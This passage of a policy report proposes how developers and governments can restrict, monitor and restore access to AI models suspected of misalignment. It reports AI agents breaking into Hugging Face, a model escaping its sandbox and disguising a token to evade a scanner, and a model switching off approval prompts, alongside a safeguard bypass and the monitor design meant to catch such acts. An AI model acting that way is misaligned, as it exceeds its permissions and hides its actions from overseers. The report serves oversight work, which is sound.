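If essential work can't be separated from confidential data, the customer could keep the logs itself. The contract should then require the customer to preserve them, run the developer's checks on them and promptly share the full sequence of log entries behind any serious warning, with names removed where possible. A customer that can't accept these terms should not use the suspect model as an agent, because nobody outside the customer could find out what the agent had done.

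The developer needs to have the right to change these terms already in place when a model becomes suspect. Under the Safety Retention option in its API terms, OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a specific customer for particular models if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep and read content that its software flags as a possible breach of its rules. This is a useful precedent, but the developer's clause should also cover the model's behaviour, because a suspect model could do harm in a session where the customer broke no rule. OpenAI also has to notify the customer in writing first, so a developer with the same requirement could pause that customer's access in an emergency until the notice takes effect.

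Privacy rules don't always forbid keeping data, even medical records. OpenAI's terms, for example, let customers who have signed its healthcare agreement process patient data on eligible services under Safety Retention.

### Acting on an alert

Logs are of little use if staff see a warning and let the model continue running. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a stricter rule. OpenAI's monitoring begins with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token. They pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, available reasoning and full sequence of activity. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of this system finding something concerning.

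The most severe alerts, such as those for a likely breach of a critical security boundary, page staff from safety, security and research at any hour. OpenAI expects these staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule would probably have changed the response to the alert of 27 June, when staff let the ExploitGym test continue.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face. It had similar monitors in July but was not running them on the tests that led to the break-in. OpenAI made this estimate in hindsight, after improving the monitors specifically to spot this kind of behaviour for its review of the incident, so they might do less well against something new. A day's warning could also have come too late for a customer of the cloud company Modal,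 whose application an agent took over on 9 July, two days before the Hugging Face break-in.

Still, the estimate is a good reason to monitor everything a suspect model does. OpenAI says monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, although this varies widely. That could be very expensive for a model with millions of users, but much less so for one with a few thousand.

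OpenAI required this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as Sol used tools in training or tests, and whenever its more powerful Astra model used tools at all. A developer with a suspect model should extend the rule to customers' sessions. It could pause only the affected customer's agents at first, then everyone's if the same behaviour appeared elsewhere. There will be false alarms, so each customer needs a contact who knows what its agents normally do and can answer within minutes.

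Even if everyone meets these targets, an hour can pass between the system detecting a problem and the pause. Microsoft's guidance likewise suggests an organisation should be able to take at least one step to contain an incident within 60 minutes of declaring it, without waiting to find the cause. Agents can do a lot in that time. OpenAI is working on software that would end a test automatically if nobody answers a page, and ultimately wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

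Until then, a developer can use the response time to set its caps. If a customer may run five agents, each may take 60 actions an hour, and the developer takes an hour to respond, the agents can take up to 300 actions before the pause. If the customer couldn't undo that many, the developer should lower the cap or respond faster. No hourly cap is low enough for an action that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a database, so a person should have to approve it first.

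## Ordering, reviewing and ending the restriction

A developer can restrict its own model within hours. Governments can also order a restriction or press for one, but they usually depend on the developer to tell them that something is wrong.

### The developer's authority

A developer's contracts give it the right to cut customers off. Its safety framework, the developer's plan for handling severe risks, should help it decide when to use that right. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level. When OpenAI judges the risk acceptable, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons might no longer hold.

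Such a condition could trigger a restriction. For example, OpenAI could record that Sol's general release depends on the agent staying within its permissions, then restrict the agent if it finds in the logs that it didn't. But the framework is less clear about what happens when a condition fails for a model already in service. For models covered by EU law, OpenAI promises to reassess the risk and update its report as appropriate.

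The framework also has three tiers for loss of control. A model in the second tier may be able to insert hidden flaws that survive expert review, and can reliably evade several kinds of monitoring. The tiers describe what a model can do rather than what it is inclined to do, so they are more useful for predicting whether restricted access would work than for judging whether the model is misaligned, which they can't settle. If a suspect model reaches the second tier, the developer can't count on vetted users to catch its bad work, and withdrawing the model is probably better than restricting it.

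OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an older document, has an internal Safety Advisory Group recommend safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversee those decisions. This process is too slow for an emergency and lets leaders reject a restriction that their own experts want. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI now considers the framework's original version, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously.

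A developer that wrote its conditions for restricting a model into its published framework would make them enforceable. METR (2026) explains that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it breaks its own framework. From 2028, Illinois will also require yearly outside audits of whether developers follow their frameworks, though not of whether their models are safe. But the threat of a fine also encourages developers to make their commitments vague.

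### The European Commission's powers

The current text of *Article 93* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply. Before the Commission makes a request, its AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue", in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. A developer could offer an allowlist, rate limits and logging, and could not quietly drop them later.

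The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, sets out the procedure. The Commission can reopen a closed case if a provider breaks its commitments or if the model's risks change significantly. In an emergency, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, but only if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the provider has broken the Act. If a developer has met all its legal duties but its model is still misaligned, the Commission would have to rely on Article 93.

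The Commission can also demand as much access to a model as the provider's own employees have, and can make the provider switch off logs that would record the Commission's work. This prevents the provider from using those logs to follow the investigation. But if the model is suspect, the Commission should keep its own record of what the model does during the tests.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. Its examples of safety measures include limiting API access to vetted users and widening access gradually as monitoring results come in. The Code presents this as a way to release a new model in stages, but a developer could also use it to narrow access to an existing one.

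These powers apply mainly to models on the EU market. METR notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. The Commission would therefore probably have had little power over IM1, the quarantined research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

### What developers have to report

American states mostly regulate large AI developers by requiring them to disclose information. METR's comparison gives the following deadlines for reporting serious incidents.

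| Rules | Deadline | In effect |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | From January 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | EU enforcement began in August 2026 |

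The definition of an incident matters more than the deadlines. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that the three state laws define an incident identically, in four categories, three of which require actual harm. The fourth requires that a model deceive its developer to get around controls or monitoring, that the deception occur outside a test designed to elicit it, and that it show "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena thought the Hugging Face attack might meet the first two conditions but that the last would be hard to meet.

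California reached the same conclusion. Mission Local reports that a state official told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. METR's findings on the agents' behaviour, which include some of the best evidence on deception, were not published until later that month. The state's attorney general has since announced an investigation. OpenAI now wants a stricter law. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, published by Engadget, reports that the company asked the state to make developers monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and compromise its confidential data.

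Even when an incident must be reported, the text of SB 53 on Counsel Stack requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. The reports are exempt from public records requests, although the state must publish anonymised totals every year from 2027. Members of the public can also file reports through the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, so a vetted customer who sees a suspect model deceive its developer can report it without waiting for the developer to act.

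*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. It concludes that California still has to ensure that government receives enough information about serious incidents. Under the present rules, a developer could restrict a model because it suspected misalignment without having to explain why to any American authority.

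A developer should therefore notify regulators whenever it restricts a suspect model, whether or not the law requires it. The first notice could be brief, giving the suspected fault, who keeps access and the date of the next review. Arnold and Llerena suggest a similar sequence for incidents, with a simple notice first and a full report once the emergency is over. They also warn that badly designed duties can discourage companies from looking for risks, and the same could happen here if every restriction brought bad publicity. Confidential notices would reduce that danger but leave the public less informed.

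### The restrictions of June 2026

The US government restricted access to two companies' models in June 2026 because it was concerned that people would misuse them for cyberattacks. Nobody had accused the models of misalignment, but the episode is still the best evidence of how a government restriction on a leading model works in practice.

The suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 began with a report by Amazon researchers of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. The company had to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend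 access to Fable 5* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

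On 26 June, the government let Anthropic return Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day to about 20 government-approved customers. Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* reports that the request to OpenAI came from the White House, whereas the order to Anthropic came from the Commerce Department. AI companies were unsure which agency was in charge.

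The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, after the company added safeguards. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a letter confirming that exporting them no longer required a licence. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. GPT-5.6 became generally available eight days later.

The government had a coherent argument. TechCentral notes that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model, with extra safeguards in Fable 5, the public version. A way around those safeguards could give anyone abilities that Anthropic itself had reserved for selected organisations. Officials also wanted to identify threats before powerful models became widely available, and waiting for a successful attack would have defeated that purpose.

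Critics objected to the evidence and the process. Anthropic said the letter gave no details. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which Fable 5 found a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a bypass. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* reported that Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and reached a similar conclusion. Congresswoman Lori Trahan complained that officials were choosing customers company by company with "No law. No process. No oversight."

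The critics have the better argument about process. Anthropic has an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but the government did not publish evidence that would let anyone check. Anthropic also accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set by law. Such a process would matter even more for a suspect model, because evidence of misalignment is usually harder to interpret than a working attack.

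The episode has practical lessons for restricting a model suspected of misalignment. A developer can't carry out a partial restriction if it can't identify its users, so it needs the allowlist and the checks behind it before anyone orders the restriction. It also has to find every route to the model. Greenberg Traurig advised customers to look for aliases, automatic upgrades and fallback settings that might still send requests to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. A restriction on a suspect model could fail if it missed any of these routes.

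The criteria for access would have to change if the model itself were the danger. Restricting access by nationality would make no sense, because the model could do the same damage through an American engineer as through a French one. If the underlying model had been misaligned, the order in which the government restored access would also have been wrong. It first readmitted the version with fewer safeguards, for organisations that protect critical systems, and those organisations would have been some of the riskiest users to start with.

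### The long-running model's pause and return

OpenAI restricted, repaired and returned to use a model it suspected of misbehaving, though only inside the company. The model could work alone for very long periods, and OpenAI had announced in the spring that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known geometry problem. The company gave it to a limited group of staff and monitored its use.

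OpenAI found behaviour that its pre-deployment tests had not revealed. The model got out of its sealed environment to publish pull request 287 and disguised an authentication token to hide it from a scanner.

OpenAI paused access and made four changes:

- It turned the observed failures into new tests, and found that doing better on them led to safer behaviour in actual use.
- It trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, after discovering that its models tended to lose track of them. This helped the model remain aligned for longer.
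- It added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session.
- It gave users a better view of what the model had done and when the monitor had intervened.

OpenAI then reran the model, with the new safeguards, in a small set of recreated situations where it had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses minor. In one of them, the model started a second coding session with a setting called "yolo", which switches off approval requests, although it didn't need that setting to do the job. OpenAI then restored limited internal access and saw no serious evasions in the following weeks.

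This is a good sequence for developers to copy. OpenAI stopped using the model before it had a full explanation, worked on both the model and the controls around it, tested the result, and then let only a limited group back in. It also published examples of what its safeguards had missed.

The replay is fairly weak evidence that the safeguards would catch new failures, because OpenAI built them after studying the same failures it used to test them. Catching those failures shows that the repair addressed known problems, but a model that found one way around a scanner may find another. OpenAI could have withheld some incidents from the engineers and tested the finished safeguards on those.

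A replay that ends without trouble is also hard to interpret, because the safeguards may have worked or the model may not have tried anything. OpenAI acknowledges that the model would not necessarily attempt the same misaligned action again, since its behaviour is partly random and the recreated environments were imperfect. The share of attempts that the safeguards caught would be the useful figure, but OpenAI published neither the number of attempts nor the number of replays.

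Catching every attempt is much stronger evidence that the safeguards work when there are many attempts than when there are few. If the safeguards miss a share m of serious attempts, the chance that they catch all of n independent attempts is (1 − m)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for m gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably plausible after a perfect result.

| Serious attempts, all caught | Miss rate that remains plausible |
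|---|---|
| 10 | Up to 26% |
| 50 | Up to 6% |
| 300 | Up to 1% |

Safeguards that miss a quarter of serious acts would still have about a 6% chance of catching every one in a test of ten. Running the same ten incidents 30 times each would not solve this problem, because the results would mostly show how the safeguards handle those ten incidents.

The replay was enough to justify OpenAI's next step, letting a limited group of employees use the model under monitoring. It would not have been enough to justify giving the model to customers with access to hospital records or bank accounts.

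### Conditions for changing the level of access

A developer should set the conditions for changing a restriction in advance, because when it has to apply them, customers will be asking for access and engineers will be proud of their fix. The table gives suggested starting values, which should be higher for models that will have more privileges.

| Change | Evidence required | Who decides | Expiry |
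|---|---|---|---|
| Loosen by one step | Safeguards catch all serious attempts in at least 300 varied trials, including incidents kept back from the engineers; enough sessions pass without a serious act | Chief executive and head of safety, who must both agree | After 90 days the earlier limits return, unless both renew the change |
| Tighten | One confirmed act outside the model's permissions, the same fault in a sibling model, or a gap in the logs | Safety officer on duty, alone | Within 7 days the head of safety confirms or replaces the new limits |
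| Withdraw | The model uses a credential nobody gave it, alters its logs or harms a third party; or a second attempted fix fails | Head of safety, alone | Within 60 days the board's safety committee sets a repair plan or retires the model |
| Restore fully | Every earlier step succeeds; outside evaluators test the model for at least 20 working days | Board's safety committee | Approval lapses after six months without a fresh review |

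Loosening the restriction requires stronger evidence than tightening it, because loosening by mistake may cause permanent harm, while tightening by mistake costs customers only a few days of some of their work. For the same reason, one person can tighten the restriction, but two must agree to loosen it. A head of safety who reports to the chief executive may still feel pressure to agree, so the board's committee should see every recommendation, including those the chief executive rejects.

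If the expiry date passes without a decision, permission to use the model should lapse, rather than the restriction. Otherwise, a busy developer could reopen a dangerous model by doing nothing. The drawback is that a developer could also leave customers waiting indefinitely by doing nothing. Requiring a written decision by a deadline, with reasons that customers can see, would limit that problem.

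Each step in lifting the restriction should change only one thing. If a developer doubles the number of users, raises the rate limit and lets the agent edit live systems in the same week, it won't know which change caused a new fault. A sensible order would be to restore text-only use first, then agents that work on isolated copies, and access to live systems last.

### How restrictions erode

Restrictions can also weaken without anyone deciding to end them, most obviously through exemptions. If a developer starts with 100 organisations and approves five more each month, each for a good reason, the list will have 160 members after a year if none leave. The newcomers will probably include the customers with the most influence. A fixed maximum would help, because once the list was full the developer would have to remove one member to admit another.

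Commercial pressure to lift a restriction grows the longer it lasts, as rivals release new models and customers move to them. A developer that expects to lose a large contract may start to doubt the evidence behind the restriction. The same pressure can lead a developer to weaken its rules. OpenAI publishes material changes to its governance framework, with reasons, within 30 days of making them, so it could relax a condition, act on the relaxed version and explain the change up to a month later. A developer should announce such a change before it takes effect and should not apply it to a model already under restriction.

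Staff in California have some protection if they report a company for ignoring its own conditions. METR explains that an employer may not retaliate against a California-based employee who reports to a government agency what they reasonably believe is a breach of SB 53. Such a breach could include violating the company's published framework, which is another reason to put the conditions in it.

Adjustments can also weaken safeguards. OpenAI made its first safeguards for the long-running model deliberately conservative, then tuned them to interrupt users less. That is reasonable, because people who get too many false alarms stop reading them, but each adjustment could make the monitor miss something it used to catch. The developer should rerun the full set of trials after every change and count any loss of detection as evidence for tightening.

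A few quiet weeks can be weak evidence that a model's fault is gone, though they are the most tempting reason to loosen a restriction. Suppose a model commits a serious act in one of every 10,000 sessions, and reviewers catch 30% of such acts. If a limited group runs 500 sessions a day, the reviewers have about a 66% chance of seeing nothing wrong in four weeks, even though the fault hasn't changed. They would need about 100,000 sessions without a detected act, or 200 days, to be 95% confident that serious acts were rarer than one in 10,000 sessions. If they caught every act, 60 days would be enough. Better monitoring can therefore shorten a restriction, which gives the developer a commercial reason to pay for it.

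Even 200 days without an incident would be weak evidence about a model that behaves well when it recognises that someone is watching, or one that has not yet had a good opportunity to misbehave. An incident-free period under tight limits mainly shows how the model behaves under those limits. GPT-5.6 went from about 20 approved customers to general release in 13 days, and two days later copies of Sol were taking part in the attack on Hugging Face. Those copies were running in an internal test without the public safeguards, so the staged release could hardly have provided evidence of what they would do.

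### Use inside the company

Customer restrictions don't affect what a developer does with a model internally. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models, often with fewer safeguards than the public version. The US order of 12 June was unusual because it covered Anthropic's foreign employees, but the company could still let American staff work with the models.

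The law gives outsiders only a partial view of internal use. SB 53 requires large developers to send California a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Only officials who need the information may read these confidential summaries. OpenAI's governance framework covers internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight.

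Developers have sometimes restricted their own use of a model. OpenAI paused the long-running model, and Fortune (2026) reported that it also paused some internal work on Astra in August 2026 until it had stronger security controls. But the scope of an internal restriction is easy to get wrong. OpenAI published its account of the long-running model's safeguards on 20 July. The next day it disclosed its own agents' part in the Hugging Face attack, which began in tests that its monitors did not cover. An internal restriction should therefore cover tests, training runs and scheduled jobs as well as employees' everyday use.

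A ban on using a suspect model to develop its successor also needs conditions for ending it. Anthropic has begun to experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which is work on making AI models more powerful. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026).

The delay gives staff time to test a model before it starts to influence later ones, and nobody has to prove that something is wrong for it to apply. But 14 days include only about ten working days, half the minimum that the EU's Code of Practice recommends for outside evaluators. A fixed delay also ends on schedule whatever the tests find. That may be acceptable for a new model with no known fault, but a suspect model should stay unavailable for capabilities research until the developer has met its conditions for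 loosening the restriction. The person who decides whether to loosen it should not be running the research that needs the model.
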